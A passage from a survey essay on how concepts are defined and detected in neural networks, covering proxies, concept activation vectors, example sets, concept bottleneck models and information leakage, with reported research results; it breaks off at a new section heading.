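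The smudges are not very strong evidence. Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching off the smudge units, which suggests that the generator didn't depend on those units to produce beds. Boge's other main example is harder to dismiss. Changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, with more confidence than it had in "panda". This mistake can't be excused like one made in bad light, because nothing that people would call a feature of the animal has changed. But the example shows that the classifier relied on something other than what people rely on, so it could still have a different concept. Boge considers that reading contrived and says he hasn't settled the matter.

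He sees a problem for science in networks whose proxies work well. In one study he describes, physicists trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass, which they could calculate from the other measurements, carried no information. In one of the two physical models they tried, the network then did no better than guessing, so it had been using information about mass that it was never explicitly given. In another study, a network called SciNet learned to predict a pendulum's position by passing the data through three units. One unit tracked the damping constant, another the spring constant, and the third was barely active.

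The researchers recognised the two constants because they already knew which quantities to compare the units with. Boge asks what would happen if a network relied on a real and general regularity that scientists had no concept for. The network would predict correctly, but the scientists would not understand why. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his trainer. Boge thinks proxies make the problem worse, because a system with real concepts might be able to explain those concepts. His examples make the problem plausible by showing that networks can find useful quantities without being told about them, but they are not instances of it, because physicists already had names for all of these quantities.

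### Concepts as abilities

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, associates having a concept with having certain abilities, and requires neither consciousness nor mental states. On his account, a network has a concept's extension if its activation patterns separate the concept's instances from everything else. It has some of the concept's meaning if it represents some of its inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Räz cites a network that learned to classify scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar" and apparently developed an airplane detector in the process. Since airplanes are relevant to both scenes, he takes such cases as evidence that networks learn relations between concepts as well as extensions. He adds that identifying the concept as "airplane" requires human interpretation.

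Boge and Räz could agree about everything a given network does and still disagree about whether it has the concept. Räz requires only "some" inferential relations, so failures elsewhere needn't matter, whereas Boge takes failures outside the familiar tasks to reveal a proxy. Read literally, Boge's definition seems to imply that the child who can add only positive numbers has a proxy for addition, which is odd because she appears to be halfway to the concept. He could answer that she can extend what she knows to negative numbers by connecting it with other things she understands. He doubts that networks can do the same, because training usually minimises one fixed measure of error. On that answer, a network has a concept rather than a proxy only if it can extend and revise it, and we can't tell whether it can from a list of its mistakes.

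### Sorting and typicality in language models

Language models allow broader tests because they can sort things, define words and produce examples, and researchers can check whether these abilities occur together. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with classic data on human categories, including Rosch's. The data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item was.

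They grouped the lists of numbers that a model uses to encode words into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched the categories, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.45 with encodings from the input layer and about 0.55 with those from each model's best layer. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which was as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

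Most of the models, however, reflected typicality only weakly. If a model encodes typicality as closeness, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The rank correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, though a version of BERT reached 0.38. Rosch and Mervis had predicted typicality with correlations of 0.84 or more just by counting shared attributes. The layers that best separated the categories were worse than the input layer at reflecting typicality.

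This finding concerns how close encodings are to each other, and a model could still answer correctly when asked whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird. The method needs access to a model's internals, so it excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Having a concept also doesn't require matching human judgments of typicality. A person who grew up in Antarctica might find penguins typical and would still have the concept "bird".

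Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress meaning more efficiently than people do. Their measure is the sum of two quantities, the information needed to identify an item's cluster and the average squared distance between items and the centre of their cluster. Clusters from the models scored better than human categories, but the clustering method, *k*-means, works by making those distances small. Human categories were not formed by minimising distances in a model's activation space, so their worse score is weak evidence of a difference between minds and models.

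### Defining a concept and applying it

A person who gives a good definition of a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask whether the same is true of language models. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant string of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), with *f\** as the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every example wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all human misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a smallest set of questions *S* such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on all of *S* must equal *f\**.

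The inference fails for a model that can misunderstand in ways people don't, because it could agree with *f\** on the whole keystone and differ elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and correctly judged that they didn't.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, taking a correct definition as the initial sign of understanding. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were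 shown, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at producing examples, with a failure rate of 23%, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%.

When Mancoridis and colleagues compare the models with people, they assume that anyone who can define a concept clearly can use it, but plenty of economics students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then misapply it. Some tasks also need more than the concept, since writing a rhyme takes control over sounds as well as knowledge of what a rhyme scheme is. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so the rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current systems. It remains true that a correct definition is evidence of a correct extension only if the two go together in the system that produced the definition, and in these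 models they often did not.

### Which sense an explanation needs

Someone who wants to find the striped pictures in a photo archive can use a network's activations as long as a probe works on photographs of that kind, whether or not the network itself uses the information.

An explanation such as "the network called this a zebra because of the stripes" means that stripes affected the score. For this to be true, some part of the network must track stripes, and changing that part must change how stripes affect the score. These are Freiesleben's two conditions. The network does not need to know that stripes are a kind of pattern, find zebras more typically striped than shirts, or be conscious. Boge's proxies are enough, as long as the explanation is limited to tasks on which the proxy works. If researchers tested the stripe detector only on daylight photographs, they have no grounds for using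 stripes to explain a prediction about a night-time photograph.

Lovering and Pavlick's experiment shows that functional role is the harder condition to establish. If researchers remove too little when testing a concept, they may wrongly conclude that it plays no part, but removing too much may lower the score by damaging the network in general. The test therefore also has to check that the other concepts remain intact after the removal.

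Judging whether a language model has a concept can look easier than it is, because the model can explain itself in words. Suppose a model labels a film review as sarcastic and, when asked, gives an excellent definition of sarcasm. Given the results of Mancoridis and colleagues, the definition is poor evidence that the model applied it to the review. A better test would be to rewrite the review so that it no longer meets the definition, changing as little else as possible, and see whether the label changes.

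## Concepts as sets of examples

Researchers must specify a concept such as "striped" or "sarcastic" before they can test a network for it, and most do so by collecting examples. On the example-set view, a concept is whatever the examples in a set *P* have in common and the counterexamples in a set *N* lack. Researchers then usually train a probe to tell the two sets apart.

This view is appealing because nobody has to put the concept into words. A dermatologist who can recognise a texture but not describe it can still pick out 50 photographs that show it. The procedure also works for many kinds of data. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) uses a hand-picked list of adjectives to specify "positive" for a network that classifies film reviews, and rows of a table about people to specify "female" for a network that predicts income. Methods that later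 treat the concept as a direction or a region in activation space also usually begin with two such sets.

The counterexamples matter as much as the examples. If *P* holds striped things and *N* holds random photographs, "patterned" may separate the two sets about as well as "striped". If *N* instead holds dotted and zigzagged things, "patterned" no longer separates them, because everything in both sets is patterned.

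### Why a set leaves the meaning open

Räz objects that sets of examples underdetermine meaning. People who label pictures rely on a meaning they already know, but the method receives only the pictures, which are a small part of the concept's extension. Many concepts fit the same pictures and differ elsewhere, so the sets can't determine which of them a part of the network represents. Räz suggests that a network may be registering a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane. He treats this as a version of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of reference, roughly the idea that everything a speaker says and does can fit more than one account of what the speaker's words refer to.

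A photograph of a shiny tube with bars that isn't a plane would distinguish Räz's two candidates, but no picture can distinguish "polygon with three corners" from "polygon with three sides", because they apply to exactly the same shapes. That difference doesn't matter for predicting how the network sorts pictures, but it does matter for explaining how the network arrives at its answer, since it might count either corners or sides.

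Many different linear probes can fit the same examples equally well. Suppose there are 100 example pictures and each activation *z* has 2,000 numbers. Then at least 1,900 independent directions *u* are perpendicular to all 100 activations, so *u · z* = 0 for each of them. Adding any such *u* to the probe's weights *w* leaves *w · z + b* unchanged for every example, but can change it by any amount for almost any other picture. A perfect fit to the examples is therefore weak evidence about what a probe detects. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts on 50 examples and 50 counterexamples each, and every probe classified its own training pictures perfectly. They add that different training procedures can produce noticeably different vectors, so the training procedure may determine which of the fitting concepts the probe represents.

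Räz's other objection concerns methods that choose the best match from a fixed list of concepts. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that the best available hypothesis may come from a "bad lot" and still be false. Räz applies this to network dissection, which labels a unit by comparing the image regions where the unit is active with regions that carry concept labels. A unit that detects shiny tubes can be labeled "plane" if "shiny tube" isn't on the list. Methods that let users supply their own examples partly avoid this problem, because users can in principle add any number and variety of examples. But users still control a concept's meaning only through examples, and in practice they can collect only so many.

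### Basketballs and the colour orange

Suppose a researcher specifies "basketball" with 50 pictures of basketballs and 50 random counterexamples. Of the basketball pictures, 48 contain orange and two are black-and-white. One counterexample, a picture of a pumpkin, also contains orange. A detector that responds only to orange would accept 48 of the basketball pictures and reject 49 of the counterexamples, scoring 97 out of 100. A basketball detector that missed four half-hidden balls would score only 96.

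Collecting more pictures from the same sources doesn't help. With 500 of each and the same proportions, the orange detector classifies 970 of the 1,000 pictures correctly. If the researcher then tests which classes "basketball" matters for, pumpkins may be among them.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for this effect in a real image classifier. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse", then ran it on pictures without horses until it had wrongly accepted 50 of them. They trained a second probe to separate those 50 from other horseless pictures, so its training examples included no horses. On new pictures, half of which contained the concept, the second kind of probe was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary kind and 50% for guessing.

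Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations, but the 74% doesn't prove that by itself. The first probe selected the training pictures for the second, so the second was bound to learn something similar, and some of the mistakes may have been cows, which share properties with horses. Their pictures of what the probes respond to are more direct evidence. The probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the probe for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there suggests the photograph was taken outdoors. At the least, the experiment shows that we can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether it has found the intended concept.

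### One network, two sets of explanations

If examples only loosely define a concept, a different collection of examples may produce a different explanation of the same network. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), using a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it once with ADE20k, a collection of 19,733 pictures, and once with Pascal, which has 10,103. Both collections have labels for objects and their parts.

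Their simplest method fitted a weighted sum of concept labels to the network's predictions and took the concepts with the largest weights as the explanation.

| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | Seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | Microphone, book, paper |
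| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Part of the difference is probably due to van Fraassen's "bad lot" problem, in which the best available explanation comes from a poor set of options. Nobody would explain a hockey arena by its road if "ice rink" were a good option. Network dissection was also unstable, giving 60 of 123 units very different labels with ADE20k and Pascal. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Units that respond to both concepts would explain such differences, but a unit's score for the other collection's label was usually too low to count as a match.

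Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, although the vectors detected their concepts well within their own collections. The researchers suspect the different mix of pictures is the cause, since 12% of the Pascal pictures contain a dog but only 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures do.

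Two vectors can point in different directions and still pick out the same things. If two units both respond to dogs, one probe may rely on the first and another on the second. Their vectors will then be perpendicular even though the probes sort pictures alike. *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) reports that vectors from Wikimedia pictures and from Pascal pictures had a similarity of only 0.15 to 0.35 in one network, but in its later layers the Wikimedia probes classified 65–85% of Pascal pictures correctly. So the low similarity that Ramaswamy and colleagues report overstates how far the two extensions differ. The low similarity still matters for explanations, because a class score may depend on only one of the two units.

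### Concepts that are harder than the classes

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network detects the bed and uses it to predict "bedroom". Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that "bed" should then be easier to learn than "bedroom". To test this, they trained linear probes for the concepts on an image classifier's activations. They scored the probes by average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept rank above pictures without it, and adjusted the scores so that rare and common concepts could be compared.

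The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, the large labelled collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes those concepts are often used to explain. In a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". Each of ten randomly chosen scenes had at least one top concept that was harder than the scene.

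The comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to predict them, while each concept had only a linear probe on activations learned for another purpose. Some concepts were also easier to predict than their class, such as "tennis court" for a performance arena. But a network can hardly use screen doors to identify bathrooms if its activations barely encode screen doors. More likely, screen doors often appear in the pictures the network classifies as bathrooms, and the method picked up that correlation.

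People also struggle to recognise concepts. On average, participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in a picture when they had 8 to look for, and 56.8% when they had 32. Anyone can supply a set of examples, but a hurriedly labelled set will probably contain mistakes.

### Drawing the sample again

Even when the pictures come from one source, the result depends on which ones are sampled. Kim and colleagues measure a concept's influence on a class as the share of the class's pictures for which a small step along the concept activation vector raises the class score. A value of 0.5 means no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may get 0.7 with one random set of counterexamples and 0.5 with another.

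They proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random counterexamples. The score may not stabilize in the same way, because it counts only the signs of the measured effects. If a concept has no real effect on a picture, the measured effect is a small error, and more data shrinks the error but leaves its sign as unpredictable as a coin flip. All the pictures share one vector, so many of these signs can change together.

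Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the counterexamples into several modest sets and averaging the scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *α-TCAV*. They would train a single vector on all the pictures and replace each yes-or-no vote with Φ(*αS*), where *S* is the measured effect, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *α* sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. An effect near zero then counts as about half a vote. Either approach makes the score more repeatable, but in the basketball case the score would still measure the influence of orange.

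When Tětková and colleagues drew new random counterexamples from the same pool, the resulting vectors had similarities of about 0.7 to 0.85. Changing the kind of counterexample can substantially change what a vector means, as Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* for a network that classifies skin lesions.

### Choosing better examples

One remedy is to vary everything except the concept. Nicolson and colleagues point out that if the stripes are on the left of every example, the vector may come to represent "stripes on the left", and that a vector labelled "striped" may also encode "red". They built a synthetic dataset, Elements, that lets researchers control the colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position of every object. Räz also recommends synthetic data, with labels for intermediate concepts such as body parts, for testing methods where the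 right answer is known. Varying the controlled properties removes accidental links between them, but a property that nobody thought to vary can still correlate with the concept, and a method that works on coloured shapes may not work on photographs.

Image generators can supply more realistic examples. *Discover and Cure* (2023) built a bank of concepts by giving each concept's name to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. This makes examples easy to produce, but a generator trained on ordinary photographs will probably draw most basketballs orange, so most examples of "basketball" would also be examples of "orange".

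Matched counterexamples prevent a detector from scoring well by relying on a known correlate. If 48 of the 50 counterexamples also contain orange, the orange detector accepts 48 basketball pictures and rejects only two counterexamples, so it scores 50 out of 100, which is no better than guessing. But if 45 of the basketball pictures and only two of the new counterexamples show a wooden floor, a floor detector would score 93. The researcher can also match for floors, hoops and jerseys, but she can match only for correlates she thinks of.

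Matching also conflicts with advice from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who suggest using examples that resemble the network's training data. If basketballs were nearly always orange in training, they will be nearly always orange in these examples too. Such examples are suitable for describing the network's behaviour on ordinary pictures, but testing whether it distinguishes basketballs from other orange things requires basketballs in unusual colours.

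Researchers can also mark where the concept appears in each picture. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes to match the outlines of objects, the probe for "car" responded less to roads and more to shiny metal. Shiny metal is closer to the concept than roads are, but it still isn't what "car" means.

Räz's more general proposal is to combine methods that have different weaknesses. A researcher might train a vector from examples and also generate an artificial image that strongly activates the same part of the network. If both results suggest the same concept, they are better evidence together than either is alone, though Räz accepts that this isn't conclusive. Agreement is worth less when the methods share a weakness. For example, the person who chose the basketball pictures might well see a ball in a generated image of an orange blob.

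Tětková and colleagues start from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. A user who enters "house" first chooses among a building, a television drama, a style of music and the United States House of Representatives. The system then shows examples and offers broader concepts, such as "building", and narrower ones, such as "cottage", until the examples match what the user had in mind. It can draw on far more pictures than the usual collections. For cats, it has 31,158 pictures, compared with 1,080 in Pascal. This helps because probes trained on 30 or 50 examples were often unstable, while those trained on more than 200 did better.

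The graph reduces ambiguity and makes it easy to include kinds of house the user might have forgotten. It can't remove other things that photographs of houses have in common, such as lawns and sky. It also loses much of the appeal of example sets, because a dermatologist can't search it for a texture that has no name.

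## Concepts as named attributes and predicates

On the attribute view, a concept is a property that people name in advance, such as "has a curved beak", and every input either has it or lacks it. Researchers still need labelled pictures to train a detector, but the pictures don't define the concept. If nearly all the labelled basketballs are orange, the concept is still "basketball", and a detector that responds to orange instead is wrong.

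*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantics, which is deciding which concepts to use and what they mean, from grounding, which is linking those concepts to patterns in the data. On the attribute view, semantics comes first, whether experts choose the attributes or a language model proposes them, as in many recent systems.

### How a bottleneck model uses attributes

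*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives the standard formula:

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

The function *g* turns a picture *x* into *k* scores, one for each attribute, and *f* predicts the class from those scores alone. In the usual probabilistic reading,

*g_i*(*x*) = P(*C_i* = 1 | *X* = *x*),

where *C_i* is 1 if the input has attribute *i* and 0 if it doesn't.

The second function is often a weighted sum. Suppose the score for "hawk" is 2 × "curved beak" + 1 × "brown wings" − 2 × "webbed feet". A photograph with attribute scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gets 1.8 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 1.4. A birdwatcher who can see that the feet aren't webbed can set the "webbed feet" score to 0, which raises the total to 2.6. Corrections like this are a large part of the appeal of these models.

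There are three ways to train the two functions. In independent training, *f* learns from the true attribute labels. In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s scores. In joint training, both learn at once, and a weight λ sets how much attribute errors count relative to class errors.

### Combining and ordering predicates

In logic, an attribute is a one-place predicate, an expression like Striped(*a*) that is true or false of a thing *a*. Predicates combine through "and", "or" and "not", so "striped and four-legged" is true of *a* when Striped(*a*) and FourLegged(*a*) are both true.

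Bottleneck models usually score the whole picture, so high scores for "striped" and "four-legged" don't show that one thing is both. A picture of a brown horse in front of a striped awning could score high on each. Some newer models score separate objects or patches instead.

The probabilities of attributes are also hard to combine. If "striped" has a probability of 0.7 and "four-legged" 0.6, the probability of both can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Multiplying the two gives 0.42, which is right only if the attributes are independent given the picture. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists the assumption that concepts are independent as one of the main weaknesses of bottleneck models.

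Predicates also form hierarchies. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example that "black" entails "dark colour". An ordinary bottleneck doesn't enforce this, so it could give a bird 0.9 for "black" and 0.6 for "dark colour", even though a bird can't be more likely to be black than to be dark. Lee and colleagues want to check networks against such constraints, including those with two-place predicates such as IsPartOf. For example, detecting a head should imply that a person is present, because a head is part of a person. They add that the choice of hierarchy affects which inferences are easy. For example, classifying dogs and cats as "pet" rather than by zoology makes it easier to predict that they appear with people.

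### Sentences and the objects that satisfy them

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, build a definition of "concept" from formal concept analysis, the branch of mathematics that Poeta and colleagues also used. It starts from a set of objects *U* and a set of sentences *S*, such as "red", that are true or false of each object. Two functions connect them:

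- *β*(*T*) is the set of all objects in *U* that satisfy every sentence in *T*.
- *γ*(*M*) is the set of all sentences in *S* that are true of every object in *M*.

A concept consists of a set of sentences *T* and a set of objects *M*, together with the functions *β* and *γ*, such that *M* = *β*(*T*) and *T* = *γ*(*M*). The function *β* returns all the objects that satisfy every sentence in *T*, and *γ* returns all the sentences that are true of every object in *M*. A set of sentences is closed if applying *β* and then *γ* returns the same set.

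Four objects can be described by whether they are red, round or a fruit. A cherry and a tomato are all three, a fire engine is only red, and a blue ball is only round.

| Sentences *T* | Objects that satisfy them, *β*(*T*) | Sentences true of all those objects | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Cherry, tomato, fire engine | Red | Yes |
| Round | Cherry, tomato, blue ball | Round | Yes |
| Fruit | Cherry, tomato | Red, round, fruit | No |
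| Red, round | Cherry, tomato | Red, round, fruit | No |
| Red, round, fruit | Cherry, tomato | Red, round, fruit | Yes |

"Fruit" is not closed, because every fruit in the table is also red and round. Adding a banana, which is a fruit but neither red nor round, makes "fruit" closed. "Red and round" is still not closed until someone adds a red ball. Closure also depends on which sentences *S* contains. If we added "smaller than a car" to *S*, "round" would no longer be closed, since all the round things here are smaller than a car.

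The definition is useful, although it is odd that a banana can turn "fruit" into a concept. Nobody could learn from these four objects whether "fruit" means anything more than "red and round". A researcher could run the same check on a labelled dataset to find attributes that its pictures can't separate.

The definition doesn't distinguish accidental links from necessary ones. If the sentences include "black" and "dark", "black" alone can't be closed as long as the table contains a black object, because every black thing is dark. "Fruit" alone isn't closed only because nobody included a banana in the table. Letting *U* contain every possible object would remove the accidental links, much as the classical theory of concepts requires definitions to hold in every possible world, but then nobody could write out the table.

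Barbiero and colleagues use the definition to say when a translation between a model's vocabulary and a person's is sound. They also connect it to bottleneck models by treating *g_i*(*x*) as the probability that *x* belongs to the objects *M_i* of concept *i*. This connection is loose, because each unit of a bottleneck corresponds to a single sentence, which may or may not be closed. A bottleneck model trained on the four objects could have a "fruit" unit even though "fruit" alone isn't a concept there.

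### Symbolic concepts without a vocabulary

In the typology of Poeta and colleagues, a symbolic concept is an attribute that people define. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, use the same term for an AND relation between parts of the input, which needs no name. Their example is the sentence "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" suggest a beginner only when they appear together.

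To measure such an interaction, they mask parts of the input and record the network's output *v*. For a set of parts *S*, the effect on input *x* is

*I*(*S* | *x*) = Σ_{*T* ⊆ *S*} (−1)^{|*S*| − |*T*|} *v*(*x_T*),

where *x_T* is the input with everything outside *T* masked. For two words, this is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. If those outputs are 1.5 with both words, 0.1 with "green", 0.2 with "hand" and 0 with neither, the interaction is 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.2.

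The effects of all possible sets add up exactly to the network's output. That is true of any function whatsoever, so it is no evidence that the network has concepts, and Li and Zhang say openly that the effects might be only a mathematical transformation. They therefore tested whether the interactions behave as concepts should, using tables, images and three-dimensional shapes:

- Only about 20–80 interactions per input had a considerable effect.
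- A list of 30–100 common interactions usually covered more than 60–80% of the strong ones found in inputs of the same class.
- When two networks learned the same task, 50–95% of the strong interactions in one also appeared in the other, compared with under 5% for randomly chosen sets.

Interactions carried over less well between inputs when the researchers randomised some labels or added noise to the data. When all the birds were blue and all the backgrounds red, networks relied less on combinations of image regions, presumably because colour alone was enough.

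These results make it unlikely that the interactions are just an artefact, but Li and Zhang find it hard to call them an essential explanation of a network. The choice of parts can also bring back people's categories. For the three-dimensional shapes, the inputs to the formula were 8–10 parts that the dataset already marked, such as "light" and "front wheel". One interaction that counted towards "motorbike" combined the light, the front wheel and the middle of the frame. People had already named each of these parts, although they have no word for the combination.

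An interaction also differs from an attribute because it is defined by its effect on the output. "Has a curved beak" would still be an attribute if a network detected curved beaks but never used them. An interaction with no effect is one of the many sets that Li and Zhang discard as noise.

### What a score of 0.7 means

The attribute view assumes that each input either has the attribute or lacks it. Suppose two annotators call a beak curved and a third calls it straight. A majority vote produces the label 1 and hides the disagreement. Training on all three votes would keep the disagreement, but the score would then estimate the share of annotators who would call the beak curved, not the probability that it is curved.

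Some attributes also come in degrees. A beak can be slightly curved, and any cut-off between curved and straight is partly conventional. Barbiero and colleagues allow for this by giving "red intensity" a distribution over a continuous range instead of a yes-or-no probability. This is sensible, but it replaces the original attribute with a quantity, and someone still has to decide how much redness makes a bird "red".

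A score of 0.7 for "curved beak" could mean that the photograph is blurred, that annotators would disagree, or that the beak is somewhat curved. Knab and colleagues point out that a score near zero is also ambiguous, since it may reflect weak evidence for the concept, evidence against it, or no information either way. If a user sets "outdoors" to 0, the model cannot distinguish "this is indoors" from "I can't tell".

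The third case arises whenever something hides the relevant part. Sinha and Zhang describe a study by Raman and colleagues in which bottleneck models still gave scores for concepts after the researchers masked the part of the picture that showed them. A high score for a hidden curved beak could be correct, because a hawk behind a branch still has a curved beak. But the model must have inferred the beak from something else, so a user would be wrong to take the score to mean that the model detected the beak itself.

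### Leakage

A score can also carry information that its label lacks. If a model gives 0.97 to every hawk with a curved beak and 0.99 to every parrot with one, both scores correctly indicate a curved beak, but the second decimal place also shows whether the bird is a hawk or a parrot. This is called leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of it. Here, *Ĉ_i* is the model's representation of concept *i*, *C_i* is the true label, *Y* is the class, and I(·;·) is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

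- Task leakage: I(*Ĉ_i*; *Y*) > I(*C_i*; *Y*), so the representation reveals more about the class than the true label does.
- Inter-concept leakage: I(*Ĉ_i*; *C_j*) > I(*C_i*; *C_j*), so it reveals more about another concept than the true label does.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a model to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no" and could not help with the task. They first trained the concept detectors without any information about odd and even, then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the detectors' two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

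The scores helped because they depend on a digit's distance from the detector's boundary, which varies with the digit's shape. The "is a 4" score roughly preserved the order of the digits along the direction in which the images vary most, and position along that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. In this extreme setup, neither detector was trained on any positive examples, so the 69% figure is a poor guide to how much a competent detector would leak. The result still shows that leakage can occur even when nothing in the detectors' training rewards it.

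Joint training rewards a model for putting extra information into its concept scores, especially when a concept is missing. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class depended on three independent attributes, but the model had labels for only two. A network given the true values of those two scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third attribute.

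### Attempts to control it

An obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding brought accuracy back down to about 50% on data where the concepts carried no information about the class. Mahinpei and colleagues trace the problems they observed to unrounded scores, although Sinha and Zhang credit them with the opposite finding, that rounded scores leak more. Mahinpei and colleagues do warn that rounding isn't a complete cure. Ten yes-or-no answers can sort pictures into as many as 1,024 groups, so even meaningless questions can reveal a good deal about a picture.

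Another approach is to measure leakage and penalise it during training. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a score for each form of leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a method that includes a leakage penalty cut task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145. However, a low score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found task leakage of 0.052 in an ordinary bottleneck and only 0.002 in a design called ECBM. ECBM's score was low because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts.

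Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. He compared two models that identify bird species using 22 named concepts. The first used only those concepts, while the second also had 500 units with no assigned meaning. The second identified 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 48% for the first, and detected the named concepts about equally well. He trained the second model with an extra penalty for predicting the wrong species when every named concept was set to its true value, and its predictions improved as he corrected more concepts.

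He also found that, for a typical species, about four of the five most heavily weighted units were the same in both models, and concluded that the models use concepts in much the same way. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because 500 small weights can together have a large effect. The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy presumably come mostly from the free units, which the named concepts don't explain.

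Free units also complicate corrections. Suppose a model gives "red wing" a score of 0.3 for a bird with red wings, and has learned to add the missing 0.7 through its free units. Correcting the score to 1 then brings the total to 1.7, which may be worse than leaving the mistake alone. Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty covers only the case where someone corrects every concept, which few users will do when there are 50.

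The most recent remedy addresses this gap. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, add a second penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse. If *S* is the set of concepts already corrected and *i* is the next one, the penalty is

max(0, ℓ_{*S* ∪ {*i*}} − ℓ_*S*),

where ℓ is the error in predicting the class. During training, they sample *S* and *i* at random, since there are far too many combinations to try them all.

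They tested this on 200 bird species, with 80 lists of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With only Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting every concept slightly reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders, the error at some point rose above its level with no corrections. Adding the second penalty lowered that share to 51.4% and cut the average worst increase in error by about 93%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

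Just over half of the orders therefore still include a harmful stage, though usually a much milder one. A user can correct "red wing" with less risk of making the prediction worse. But the penalty leaves the free units in place, so the named concepts and their scores are still only part of the reason for the prediction, and the model provides no measure of how large that part is.

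## Concepts as directions and subspaces

While the attribute view starts from properties that people name, the direction view treats a concept as a direction *v* in the activation space of one layer of a network. The further an input's activation *z* extends along *v*, the more of the concept the input has, so *v · z* measures, for example, how striped an input is without requiring a cut-off. Researchers can also move an activation along *v* and observe how the output changes.

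### From examples to a class score

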